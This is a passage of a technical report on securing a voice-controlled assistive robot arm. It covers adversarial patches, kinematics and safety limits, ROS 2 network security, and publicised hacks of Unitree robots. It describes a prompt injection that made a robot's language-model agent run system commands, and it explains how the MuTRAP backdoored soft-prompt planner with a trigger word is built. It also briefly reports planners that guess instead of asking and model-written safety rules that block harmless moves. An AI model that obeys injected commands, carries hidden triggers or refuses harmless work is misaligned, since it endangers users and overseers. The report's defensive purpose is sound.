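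The example arm's fixed camera would also see the sticker and the real cup in the same picture. In the study, requested objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and Iranmanesh and Liu expect a sticker to score in the same range, so the program might choose either one. The arm could be vulnerable if it combines an outlining model with CLIP, and Intel's recipe has a similar two-part structure. The experiment did not cover SAM 3, so a builder who uses it should test it with labelled objects.

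### Printed patterns that disrupt the model

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern calculated to make a vision model fail. It needs no readable words, and to a person it usually looks like coloured noise. The search works as it does for adversarial sound, except that one pattern *p* has to affect many pictures *x*:

maximise the average difference between *f(x)* and *f(x with p added)*

Here *f* is the model. The program averages over different scenes, and often over changes in brightness and angle, so that the pattern it finds still works when somebody prints it and puts it on a table.

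Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, studied an attacker who sees only the first few images of a task and must design one fixed patch from them. "Partially observable" refers to this limit on the attacker. The robot sees the patch for the rest of the task. The attacker also needs some information from inside the model, such as which parts of the picture influence it most, but cannot change the model or command the arm.

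The team tested the attack in simulation on two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and Hume. With patches designed from the first 30 images, OpenVLA failed an average of 81% of its tasks and Hume about 84%. With 10 images, OpenVLA failed about 59%. The researchers counted every failure as a successful attack, including those that would have happened anyway. In a separate study described below, OpenVLA failed about 31% of similar tasks with no patch present, so the patch probably caused only part of the 81%.

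The physical test is more convincing because it has its own baseline. Wang and colleagues put a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, in front of an overhead camera that guided a real arm running OpenVLA. The arm attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success at moving a toy tiger between bowls fell from 58% to 8%.

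The set-up resembles the example arm, which has a detector in place of the vision-language-action model. Detectors are vulnerable too. The survey by Li and colleagues lists physical attacks on detectors from as early as 2018 and includes patches that hide an object or make its detected position less accurate. If a patch hides the cup, the arm should report that it can't find it. A patch that shifts the detected region is worse, because the arm then reaches for the wrong point.

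An attacker may not need access to the victim's model. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculated patches on one robot model and used them unchanged on four others in simulation. Those four succeeded in 93% to 99% of tasks without a patch and 24% to 50% with one. A random pattern of the same size lowered their success rates to between 76% and 92%, so most of the drop came from the calculated pattern rather than from having an unfamiliar object on the table.

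The location of the patch also determined which object the robot failed to handle. In tasks with two objects, the researchers put the patch under the second one. With each version of the patch, the robot completed at most 10 of 300 runs. In 87% to 90% of the failed runs, it had already handled the first object correctly. Someone who wanted to disrupt only the handling of the red cup could therefore put the patch under it. The simulated patch was large, at 25 centimetres square, but it might pass for a place mat on a dining table.

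These attacks mainly stop the robot from finishing its task. Making it perform a particular wrong movement is harder, but *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents natural-looking patches designed to steer a robot towards an action the attacker has chosen.

### Removing the influence of words and patterns

Several defences try to stop a model from treating writing as evidence of what an object is. *Dyslexify* (2025) locates the parts of CLIP that respond to written words and suppresses them while the model runs, without retraining. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) takes a similar approach. It needs to search for the relevant parts only once per model, which took less than a minute on a data-centre processor for each of the five versions of CLIP tested. Iranmanesh and Liu note that *Dyslexify* reduces these mistakes but does not eliminate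 them.

Suppressing writing also removes information the user may need. If the user asks for "the jar marked sugar", the arm has to read the label. The program could read labels in a separate step and use the result only when the request mentions a label. For "red cup", it would ignore all writing and could check the average colour of the pixels in the object's region of the image. The word "red" on a blue cup barely changes that average, but coloured lighting can still cause errors.

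Simple image processing gives little protection against patches. Wang and colleagues tried blurring and compressing the picture, but OpenVLA's average failure rate fell only from 81% to between 79% and 80%.

In *RECLAIM*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a more selective method. Their program looks for areas of the image that attract an unusual share of the model's attention, after allowing for the robot's arm. It blurs, greys out or fills in each area, and keeps the edit if the model's attention moves away from the area and its choice of action doesn't become much less certain. In simulation, this raised OpenVLA's success rate under one attack from 0% to 52.9%, compared with 68.8% without a patch or the defence.

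The method roughly doubled the average time per decision, from 265 to 549 milliseconds. When no patch was present, it also reduced success on long tasks from 50% to 30%. The patches were designed without the defence in mind, so the results don't show how it would perform against an attacker who knew about it. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead retrains the part of the model that processes pictures. This takes more work and isn't possible if the builder can only rent the model.

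### Comparing views, depth and size

A second camera lets the program check an object from another angle. A sticker that is readable from above may be invisible from the side. If the program finds the cup separately in each picture, it can calculate two positions for it and stop when they are too far apart. The limit has to allow for calibration errors. If each camera can be off by 1.75 centimetres, two correct results may be 3.5 centimetres apart.

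Iranmanesh and Liu also recommend confirming an object from several views before storing its position, though they did not test this. A second camera would help less against the patches made by Liu, Lin and colleagues, which worked on robots with one camera over the scene and another on the wrist. Their experiment shows that a patch can remain effective when two cameras see it from different angles. However, both pictures went into the same model, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from two independent detectors.

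Depth readings support a cheaper check, because the program can calculate an object's real size:

width = width in pixels × depth / focal length

A region 96 pixels wide at a depth of 0.50 metres is 96 × 0.50 / 600 = 0.08 metres wide, which is reasonable for a cup. The top of a cup should also be several centimetres above the table. A flat sticker, a photograph of a cup, or a knife lying on the table is too low, so the check would probably have rejected most of the items that Iranmanesh and Liu's robot picked up. It would not reject a blue cup with a label, because that cup is the right size.

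Iranmanesh and Liu also suggest identifying the object again just before the grasp. This protects against outdated entries in a stored map and against somebody moving the cup after the first picture. It may not help against a label, because the sticker was still in view when their robot picked up the wrong object, and the same model could easily repeat the mistake.

### Asking when two objects match

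If the program finds two regions above the threshold, the arm can ask, "Which red cup do you mean?" An ordinary program should decide when to ask, since a language model may fail to do so. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes a robot planner that could ask a simulated user questions. When a vague instruction fitted several objects, it sometimes picked one arbitrarily without asking. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* attributes many of its wrong choices to models that were overconfident in highly uncertain situations, so the planner's own confidence is a poor basis for deciding when to ask.

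Counting regions is more reliable but can also go wrong. In *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints*, the phrase "black bowl" could return two bowls when the user wanted only one, which is a good reason to ask which one. But the system sometimes split one object into several detections or merged two similar objects into one. With these errors, the example arm would ask an unnecessary question after a split and fail to offer the user a real choice after a merger.

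The question also gives some protection against a typographic attack. If a labelled blue cup and the real red cup both pass the threshold, the arm asks the user instead of taking the one with the higher score. It can point a light at each candidate in turn, so the user doesn't have to describe them. An attacker can prevent the question by covering the red cup with a napkin, which leaves the labelled cup as the only match. Then either the colour check has to reject the labelled cup, or the user has to notice that the light is on the wrong cup.

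## Computing joint angles and moving the arm

The vision program has located the rim of the red cup at (0.375, −0.0375, 0.10) metres from the arm's base. Inverse kinematics converts this position into the joint angles needed to reach it.

### Solving a simplified arm

Three joints are enough to show the method, so this simplification leaves out the example arm's other three, which are in the wrist. Suppose the arm has a base that turns, an upper arm 0.30 metres long (l1) and a forearm 0.25 metres long (l2), with the shoulder 0.10 metres above the table and the gripper at the end of the forearm.

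The program first works out which way the base should face and how far away the cup is. The function atan2 gives the direction of a point from its coordinates:

```
base angle = atan2(−0.0375, 0.375) = −5.7°
reach      = √(0.375² + 0.0375²)   = 0.377 m
```

The minus sign means that the base turns to the right. The rim is level with the shoulder, so the upper arm, the forearm and the line from the shoulder to the rim form a triangle with sides of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.377 metres. The law of cosines gives the angle at the elbow, and the shoulder angle follows from it:

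```
cos(elbow) = (reach² − l1² − l2²) / (2 × l1 × l2)
           = (0.1420 − 0.0900 − 0.0625) / 0.1500 = −0.070
elbow      = −94.0°
shoulder   = atan2(0.25 × sin 94.0°, 0.30 + 0.25 × cos 94.0°) = 41.4°
```

An elbow angle of 0° means a straight arm, and a negative angle folds the forearm downwards. The same cosine also corresponds to an elbow angle of +94.0°, with the shoulder at −41.4°. This second solution puts the gripper at the same point but the elbow 10 centimetres below the table top. Both solutions satisfy the equations, so a separate check has to reject the second.

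Forward calculation, from the angles back to the point, confirms the result. The forearm slopes at 41.4° − 94.0° = −52.6°, so:

```
reach  = 0.30 × cos(41.4°) + 0.25 × cos(−52.6°)        = 0.377 m
height = 0.10 + 0.30 × sin(41.4°) + 0.25 × sin(−52.6°) = 0.10 m
x      = 0.377 × cos(−5.7°)                            = 0.375 m
y      = 0.377 × sin(−5.7°)                            = −0.037 m
```

This matches the cup's position to within rounding. The forward calculation has only one answer and is very fast, so a builder can run it on every solution before the arm moves.

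### Solving six joints by repeated correction

For a six-joint arm, the program also has to match the gripper's orientation. Some arms have three wrist axes that meet at one point, so the program can calculate the joint angles with an exact formula. For other arms, the program usually starts with guessed angles and improves them. Sikorski and colleagues' program for their four-joint arm calculates where the gripper would be at the guessed angles, compares this with the target, corrects the angles and repeats.

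The correction uses the Jacobian, a table of how far the gripper moves in each direction when each joint turns slightly. Suppose the first guess for the simplified arm is 45° at the shoulder and −90° at the elbow, which would put the gripper 37 millimetres from the rim. One correction changes the angles to 41.9° and −94.5° and reduces the error to about 2 millimetres. A second correction reduces it to a small fraction of a millimetre.

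If the target is out of reach, the error never falls to zero, so the program must limit the number of corrections and report failure when it reaches the limit. Otherwise it could run forever, or return the closest angles it found as if they were a solution.

These solvers are very reliable when the target is within the arm's reach. *Singularity Avoidance in Inverse Kinematics* (Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee, 2026) compared 12 solvers on a simulated seven-joint arm. All five conventional solvers came within a millimetre of every target, typically in about a millisecond or less. A neural network that estimated the angles in one step never came that close, and missed by about 10 millimetres on average. When a conventional solver started from the network's estimate, it succeeded every time. The test covered only position, so it provides little evidence about errors in the wrist.

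### What happens near full extension

The simplified arm can reach 0.55 metres from its shoulder. As it approaches that distance, the elbow has to turn further and further to move the gripper outwards by another centimetre. For the shoulder and elbow, the determinant of the Jacobian measures this loss of mobility:

determinant = l1 × l2 × sin(elbow)

Ignoring its sign, the Jacobian determinant is 0.0748 with the elbow at 94° and about 11 times smaller, 0.0065, at 5°, when the arm is almost straight. To move the gripper outwards at 10 centimetres a second, the elbow has to turn at 29° a second at 94° and about 480° a second at 5°. A fully straight arm can't move its gripper outwards at all. A position where the arm loses a direction of movement is called a singularity.

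The damped least-squares method keeps the joint movements small near a singularity. Each correction is:

joint change = Jᵀ (J Jᵀ + λ² I)⁻¹ × gripper change

J is the Jacobian, Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The number λ sets the damping. A larger λ gives smaller joint movements, but the gripper covers less of the requested distance in each step.

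The effect is easiest to calculate in the direction in which the gripper is hardest to move. If σ is the distance the gripper moves in that direction per unit of joint movement, one step covers this share of the requested distance:

share = σ² / (σ² + λ²)

With λ at 0.05, one of the settings that Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee used, the simplified arm covers 93% of the distance when the elbow is at 94° but less than 5% when it is at 5°. Near full extension, the joints stay slow, so the gripper lags behind its target. This is usually the safer error when the arm is beside a person, although a lagging gripper can release a cup too early.

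Damping reduces accuracy and isn't needed where the arm moves freely. *Safety-related Tasks within the Set-Based Task-Priority Inverse Kinematics Framework* (2019) uses a rule that sets the damping factor λ to zero while σ is above a threshold. As σ falls below the threshold, the rule raises λ to a maximum of half the threshold.

Damping may also get stuck if the arm is already at a singularity and receives a command for a movement that its joints can't begin, as Müller (2024) describes in *Analytically Informed Inverse Kinematics Solution at Singularities*. For example, when a straight arm receives a command to pull the gripper directly back, the calculated joint change is zero. Müller's solution first moves the joints slightly, to a nearby position where the ordinary calculation works.

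For the example arm, rejecting targets more than 0.50 metres from the shoulder is simpler. At that distance, the elbow needs to turn at only about 50° a second to move the gripper outwards at 10 centimetres a second. The rule reduces reach by 5 centimetres, but it prevents an attacker from causing sudden joint movements by setting a target at the edge of the arm's full reach.

### Planning a path around obstacles

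The joint angles describe where the arm should finish, and a path planner finds a way to get there. If the arm carries the cup to a tray at the same distance but 46° further around the base, turning only the base moves the gripper along an arc. Halfway through, the gripper is 3 centimetres outside the straight line from start to finish. A glass standing there would be in the way even if that line were clear.

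MoveIt, motion planning software that many ROS 2 robots use, checks whether the arm would collide with objects, which it represents as detailed models, simple shapes such as boxes and cylinders, or a map of occupied space built from sensor data. These checks can take close to 90% of the computing time in motion planning. MoveIt can skip the check for pairs of objects listed in the allowed collision matrix. The builder needs these exceptions because the gripper has to touch a cup to pick it up.

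But MoveIt's *Planning Scene* tutorial explains that the checker reports no collision for a listed pair even when the two objects overlap. An exception for the gripper and the cup should therefore end when the arm releases the cup, and the arm and a person should never be a listed pair.

The planner also can't avoid an obstacle that is missing from its model of the surroundings. PickNik's *Planning Scene*, a guide to the commercial version of MoveIt, calls this model the "source of truth" for motion planning and explains that sensor data and ROS 2 service calls can change it. A cloth over a glass, a bad depth reading or a forged message could therefore produce a path through an object. The builder can store the table, the wheelchair and the user's usual seat as fixed obstacles that sensor data can't remove.

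### Limits on joints, speed and force

The software turns a path into a movement by assigning a time to each point. MoveIt can keep each joint within maximum speeds and accelerations only if someone has specified them. Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee also describe some solvers that require every solution to stay within limits on joint positions and speeds. This is stricter than damping, which makes fast joint movements less likely but still allows them.

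Even with a limit on joint speed, the gripper can move faster when the arm reaches farther. If the base turns at 30° a second, the gripper moves at about 20 centimetres a second at the cup's distance and 29 at full extension, and the other joints can add to this. The controller should therefore limit the gripper's speed as well, and ideally the elbow's, since the elbow can also hit someone.

The same problem affects force. Limiting a motor's current limits its torque, or turning force, but the push at the gripper also depends on the arm's position. When the simplified arm pushes outwards, each newton-metre of torque at the elbow produces about 5 newtons with the elbow at 94° and about 84 newtons at 5°. A torque limit that seems gentle when the gripper is beside the cup could let the arm crush a hand against a wall when the arm is almost fully extended. This is another reason for the 0.50-metre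 limit.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, an international standard for industrial robots that was revised in 2025, includes two protections for people nearby. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches. With power and force limiting, the robot can still touch someone, but it can't press or strike too hard. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the US standards body ANSI, also lists a new test of the maximum force that Class I robots can exert. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, explains that this class is for very weak robots, whose control systems have to meet less strict requirements.

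A builder can use these ideas but can't claim the standard covers an assistive arm at home, because ISO excludes consumer products, healthcare robots and aids for people with physical impairments. The low requirements for weak robots would also be a poor guide here, because someone who can't move away is easier to injure than a factory worker.

### Why a reachable target may still be wrong

All these calculations test whether the arm can make a movement. *Lang2Manip* (Ud Din, Rosell and colleagues, 2025) shows how a language model's plan can fail this test. Its planner chooses from four actions: pick, place, move and push. Other programs then calculate the grasp, the joint angles and a collision-free path. In 20 simulated trials, a robot arm had to put a marker and an eraser in a holder, starting from different positions each time.

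The arm completed 17 of 20 trials (85%). Most of the failures came from grasps it couldn't reach or positions the language model had calculated incorrectly. Path planning succeeded in 92% of cases, and most of its failures involved targets near the edge of the workspace or in clutter. These results give only a rough picture of where such a system fails, because they come from one task and include only three failed trials.

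When inverse kinematics fails, the system reports the failure to the language model, which can revise its plan. This is useful if the cup is just out of reach, but the new plan may contain an object or destination that the user never approved. The example arm should treat the new plan as a new command, repeat every check, and ask the user after one or two failures. Otherwise, an attacker whose first target is unreachable gets more attempts without doing anything.

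The researchers measured whether the simulated arm finished the task, whether it could find a path, and whether the plan was correct. These tests don't show whether a movement would be safe for a person. If the user's hand is resting on the table at (0.30, 0.20, 0.02), the simplified arm reaches it with a base angle of 33.7°, a shoulder angle of 29.8° and an elbow angle of −96.2°. The elbow is far from full extension, and the solution is as good as the one for the cup. If the vision program labels the hand as the red cup, inverse kinematics will send the gripper to the hand.

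A collision check helps only if the software detects the hand and doesn't treat it as the object to grasp. Even a perfect collision check misses other dangers. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a person steer a real seven-joint arm while one safety filter blocked only collisions and movements beyond the joint limits. When the arm carried a cup of water over some books, it still broke a common-sense rule, such as one against holding water above books, in 65% of time steps on average, compared with none when it carried a dry sponge.

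A second filter added common-sense rules written by a language model, and violations of those rules fell to zero. A danger the model overlooked would not count as a violation. In a separate test, the model found 99% of the rules on the researchers' list, but about 40% of its rules weren't on that list. Such extra rules would make the arm refuse some harmless movements. A builder who wants to know whether a movement makes sense, as well as whether it is possible, has to check the plan before it reaches this stage.

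### Which limits catch an attacker's changes

When an attacker misleads an earlier stage, the motion limits catch some of the resulting changes and miss others:

| What the attacker changes | Limit that can catch it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Target point | Maximum reach and a permitted zone | Any wrong point inside the zone, including a hand |
| Coordinate frame | A check against a fixed marker; the permitted zone, if the error is large | A small shift, or a mirrored position that is still on the table |
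| Speed | Joint and gripper speed limits in the controller | A slow movement to the wrong place |
| Order of actions | None of the limits on reach, speed or force | Permitted movements in a harmful order |
| Known obstacles | Fixed obstacles; the force limit, after contact | Contact too light to trigger the force limit |

A changed coordinate frame is hard to notice because the movement looks normal. If the program swaps left and right, the target moves from 3.75 centimetres right of the centre line to 3.75 centimetres left of it. The base angle changes from −5.7° to 5.7°, and the shoulder and elbow angles stay the same. This would not trigger any joint, speed or force limit, but the gripper would close 7.5 centimetres from the cup.

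The controller also needs rules about the order of actions. Suppose an attacker makes the arm pick up the cup, open the gripper and then move to the tray. All three actions are on the permitted list, and every position and speed is within its limit, but the cup falls. The controller could refuse to open the gripper unless the cup is resting on something. This rule would prevent the drop without identifying who gave the command, but the builder has to anticipate each such case.

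The controller should enforce its own fixed maximum speed and accept only lower values. If the planner can set the maximum in a function call, an attacker who controls the planner can change it. A limit enforced only in the path planner also fails if an attacker can send forged messages directly to the controller.

### When a model outputs movements instead of a target

A vision-language-action model outputs actions rather than a target that a program could test. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of output, including gripper velocities, small changes in the gripper's position and joint torques. Some models produce a series of future actions from one observation.

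The type of output determines which checks are possible. If the model outputs a change in position, the controller can add it to the current position, check the result against the permitted zone and then use inverse kinematics as before. It can predict the next position from a velocity in the same way. Torques are harder to check because the movement also depends on the arm's weight, its current speed and whatever it is holding, so a builder should prefer a model that outputs positions or velocities.

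Limits on joint position, speed and force still apply, but limiting the size of each step doesn't prevent a series of small steps from adding up to a dangerous movement. At 20 commands a second, a maximum step of 1 centimetre allows the gripper to travel 10 centimetres in half a second. Each of the ten steps is within the limit, but the gripper may end up touching a person's hand. The controller therefore has to check every step against the position of the hand as well as the size limit.

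Researchers have built filters that do this without retraining the model. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes several based on control barrier functions, which limit how quickly the arm may approach an obstacle. In its simplest form, the rule is:

approach speed ≤ α × remaining distance

With α at 10 per second, the arm may approach at up to 50 centimetres a second when it is 5 centimetres away, and up to 10 centimetres a second at 1 centimetre. At each step, the filter searches for the smallest change to the model's command that satisfies the rule.

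*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested such a filter on π0.5. The filter surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five virtual ellipsoids and keeps them away from another ellipsoid around the obstacle. A depth camera measures the obstacle once, and the program then tracks its movement in the picture. In simulation, the filter reduced the share of runs in which the obstacle was disturbed from 65.62% to 27.27% and hardly changed the share of completed tasks.

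Part of the benefit came from protecting more than the gripper. A version that guarded only the gripper disturbed stationary obstacles in 31.31% of runs, compared with 25.19% for a version that also guarded the wrist and forearm. A builder who checks only the gripper's position would miss some of these collisions.

Agarwal also tested the filter on an SO-101, a low-cost table-top arm from the same family as Seeed Studio's kit. The arm touched a bottle or box in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 tasks with the filter, compared with 13 without. The sample is small and the obstacles were not people, but the arm and tasks resemble those in this report's example.

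If the filter can't find a safe command, the arm carries out the original one. A builder should fix this before using the filter near anyone. The example arm should stop instead, unless it is holding something that would be dangerous to hold still, such as a hot cup over the user's lap.

The filter also depends on correct identification of what to avoid. Agarwal's system uses a vision-language model to name the obstacle, and in 6 of 624 simulated runs the wrong name led it to guard a different object. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) instead uses a written instruction that names the object to avoid, and its distance calculation includes anything the arm is holding. On a voice-controlled arm, an attacker could change such an instruction in the same ways as any other command. The builder can reduce this risk by letting spoken instructions add obstacles but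 never remove the fixed ones, such as the user's seat.

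## Securing the network, the permissions and the supplied models

The controller's limits and filters rely on its messages coming from the right programs. On an arm that runs ROS 2, any program on the network can send those messages unless the builder prevents it.

### How ROS 2 programs exchange messages

In ROS 2, a program publishes messages to a topic, and every program subscribed to that topic receives them. The example arm's planner could publish function calls to a topic named `/function_call` that the vision program subscribes to. Neither program needs the other's address, because a lower layer of software called DDS (Data Distribution Service) connects them. When a program starts, DDS announces its topics on the local network and links it to every program that uses the same topics and has the same domain number, which is 0 by default.

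This lets a developer replace the planner or add a camera without changing the other programs. It also lets a visitor's infected laptop join domain 0 over the home Wi-Fi and publish a call that puts the cup at the edge of the table. The vision program would accept the call, because several programs may publish to one topic and nothing in the message proves who sent it. The laptop could also subscribe to the camera pictures. DDS has security features that prevent this, but ROS 2 leaves all of them off by default (Fazzari, 2019, *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*).

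The Go2, a four-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, had a severe form of this weakness. *CVE-2026-27509 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a topic that accepted program code without checking the sender, so anyone on the same network could publish code to it. The robot saved the code and ran it with full administrator rights when somebody pressed a particular button on the remote control.

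### What the security extension adds

Secure ROS 2, or SROS2, is the set of tools that turns on the security features of DDS. It gives each program a private key and a certificate. The certificate is a file that links the program's name to its public key, and it is signed by an authority that the builder creates. When two programs connect, each checks the other's certificate and requires proof that the other holds the matching private key. The infected laptop has no certificate from the builder's authority, so the arm's programs will not communicate with it.

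A second signed file lists the topics that each program may read or publish. If this file allows the planner to publish only to `/function_call`, the other programs will not accept joint angles from the planner. SROS2 can also encrypt the messages. According to *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), this stops outsiders from reading messages or recording them and sending them again later.

The main drawback of ROS 2's security tools is the work of setting them up. The ROS 2 documentation lists six files for each enclave, a group of one or more programs that share a set of permissions. Putting the whole robot in one enclave is easier, but it gives the planner the same permissions as the controller. *SROS2* (2022), a paper that presents the tools, acknowledges that the system's complexity makes it prone to human error, for instance when developers distribute the permission files.

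Two default settings make such errors hard to notice. If a program's security files are missing, the program starts anyway, without security. The builder can prevent this by setting `ROS_SECURITY_STRATEGY` to `Enforce`, but this has no effect unless `ROS_SECURITY_ENABLE` is also set to `true`. If `ROS_SECURITY_ENABLE` is lost when someone reinstalls the software, every program starts unprotected and the arm still works normally. An assessor should start an unsecured program on another computer and confirm that it can't receive anything from the arm.

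Encryption also takes processing time, nearly all of it for pictures. A depth camera that sends 640 by 480 pixels 30 times a second, at 5 bytes per pixel, produces about 46 megabytes a second. Six joint angles of 8 bytes each, sent 200 times a second, produce less than 10 kilobytes a second. If encryption slows the arm, the builder can run the vision program on the computer that the camera plugs into, so the pictures never cross the network.

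### Weaknesses in the security extension

The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes 2022 work by Deng and colleagues, who found design flaws in SROS2 that could let a program keep access it should no longer have. The survey also cites Alias Robotics, a security company that documented about 15 significant vulnerabilities in DDS software and found more than 643 DDS services open to the internet in 34 countries. Some of these flaws are in the layer that performs the security checks, so builders have to keep both DDS and ROS 2 up to date.

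An attacker already on the robot's computer can bypass the checks. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019), in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, point out that DDS security assumes a secure operating system. They exploited this assumption in two ways, by using a program to spy on the encryption software and by altering a file that tells DDS where to find its sensitive data.

Message security also doesn't guarantee that the arm will keep working. *Securing Swarms* (2025) mentions experiments in which attackers flooded topics with messages. A flood of ordinary network traffic could delay even a system that rejects every forged message.

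Finally, a valid signature proves only which program sent a message. Checking signatures would have blocked the false distance readings described earlier, because they came from an outside program. But if a sticker misleads the vision program, that program signs the wrong position and the controller accepts it. Likewise, a planner that follows a visitor's instructions signs the resulting commands, and the controller accepts them.

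### One sentence to a humanoid robot

Unitree's G1 humanoid robot has a language-model agent that turns spoken requests into actions. Qu, Xu and Xiao reported in *Skynet Starter Kit*, a December 2025 talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg, that one spoken or typed sentence to this agent was enough to run code on the robot with administrator rights. This gave them access to the camera's live picture and the loudspeaker. They said they could take over any G1 connected to the internet by combining this attack with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service.

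According to *39C3*, heise online's report on the talk, the agent used ChatGPT's language model, and the attackers used a prompt injection to make the agent execute system commands. The agent already had permission to run these commands, so the attackers did not need to break encryption or guess a password at that step. The demonstration shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds or how other robots would respond.

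The same talk also covered weaknesses unrelated to language. The G1's radio remote control used no encryption, and the team could steer other people's robots with it. They also modified the motion software so that a robot punched a test dummy when it received a codeword. Because of this modification, the punches are not evidence of what one sentence can do to an unmodified G1.

Reports of an earlier demonstration at GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai, describe a similar attack. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that Qu and Xu used a spoken command to take control of a Unitree humanoid through its built-in agent, then used that robot to attack others. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* adds that the second robot was offline and was attacked over short-range radio, so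 speech was the way into the first robot only. Both reports are brief and second-hand. Two of the same researchers also carried out the Hamburg demonstration, so the GEEKCon demonstration is not independent confirmation of the Hamburg result.

In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, Qiao (2025) describes watching Qu take over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute and make it rush forward, swinging its fist. The article does not mention a spoken command. A robotics engineer quoted in the article says such robots are open to attack because manufacturers often leave remote login and low-level control switched on for developers, who find them useful.

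### Two other attacks on Unitree robots and the maker's response

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a separate Bluetooth flaw in September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that it affected the G1 and H1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots. The attacker had to be within Bluetooth range, and the attack did not involve the language model. The robots used fixed encryption keys, which Makris had already published. A hijacked robot could then attack others nearby. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May, but the company had stopped answering by July.

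On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* also reports the company's position that its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only if the user allows it. Working offline doesn't protect against an attack over Bluetooth. A year later, Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* cited a press report that independent researchers had still not documented a public firmware patch.

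In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two further attacks, both on the G1 EDU. One went through the robot's AI chatbot service but didn't require tricking a language model. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the service accepted an uploaded file with almost no checks on where it was stored, and another program then ran the file as administrator. *CVE-2026-76639* (INCIBE, 2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, adds that every program on the robot could read an encryption key stored there. The other attack started over Bluetooth and relied on a cloud service that released a robot's key to people who didn't own the robot.

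Unitree responded better this time, correcting the cloud service within about two months and paying Laflamme $5,000. He called the cooperation close to ideal. Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine, reports that the company had also prepared patches for most of the other problems but had not announced whether any public firmware included them. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* also reports no confirmed firmware fix as of 27 August, when Laflamme published his findings.

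Unitree told the researchers behind the Hamburg talk that it could close the radio flaw only in its next generation of hardware. Heise online's report includes no reply from Unitree about the language-model agent, so an owner should not assume that the company has fixed it.

### What the planner's process may do

A misled planner that can only call functions from a fixed list can cause one bad movement. If the planner can also run code, the damage depends on the permissions of its process, the running copy of the program. If the process runs under an ordinary user account, an attacker can read that account's files and use any keys stored there. With administrator rights, the attacker controls everything on the computer. Laflamme says he could, among other things, disable a G1's collision detection and replace its onboard AI models.

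Even with a fixed list of functions, an arm can be attacked if its program handles the arguments carelessly. If the software puts the object name into an operating system command, an attacker who controls the name could add a second command after "red cup". Universal Robots, a maker of industrial arms, had a similar flaw in its PolyScope 5 software. A network service passed its input to the operating system without removing special characters, according to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*. An attacker who could reach the service needed no password. The company fixed the flaw in version 5.25.1, and nobody had reported an attack that used it. On the example arm, the program should compare each name with the list of known objects and never put it into a system command.

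The following permissions would be enough for "Put the red cup on the tray":

| Program | May read | May publish | Other access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | Microphone sound | Transcript | None |
| Planner | Transcript | Function call | The model supplier's server, if the model runs in the cloud |
| Vision program | Camera pictures, function call | Object positions | None |
| Plan check | Transcript, function call, object positions | Approved call | None |
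| Motion program | Approved call, object positions, joint angles | Planned path | None |
| Controller | Planned path, halt command | Joint angles | Motors |

Here, the motion program performs the inverse kinematics and path planning. Each program can read its own settings and model files but not change them, and none can start other programs or run as administrator. An attacker who takes over the planner can request a bad movement, but can't send a path to the controller, raise the speed limit or look through the camera.

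SROS2 can enforce the rules about topics, with a separate enclave for each program. It can't stop a program from opening files or starting other programs, so the operating system has to enforce the rules about those actions. The simplest way is to run each program under its own user account and make its private key readable only by that account. Otherwise, a hijacked planner could copy the controller's key and impersonate the controller. OSRF, the foundation behind ROS, also tells developers to remove the authority's private keys before they copy the security files to a robot. Anyone who finds those keys can sign new permissions for any program.

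The arm should also have its own Wi-Fi network or a wired connection, with Bluetooth turned off when nobody needs it. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of Alias Robotics, gives similar advice to Unitree owners in IEEE Spectrum's article. A separate network keeps out a visitor's laptop, but it would not have stopped the spoken attack on the G1.

### A planner with a hidden trigger

Permissions also limit a builder's losses if the planner was malicious from the start. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues built such a planner in *MuTRAP* (2025, presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026). It behaves normally until a trigger word appears in the command.

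The attack targets soft prompts, a common way of adapting a large model to one job. The model stays unchanged on a server, and a developer trains the soft prompt, a short block of numbers that the robot sends with each request to steer the model towards suitable plans. In these experiments, the block took up 64 token positions. The attacker either trains the soft prompt or supplies its training data, and needs no access to the robot or the large model.

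The attacker first searches for two-token triggers that push the model strongly towards a harmful plan. The next step is to train the soft prompt on ordinary requests and on copies that contain a trigger:

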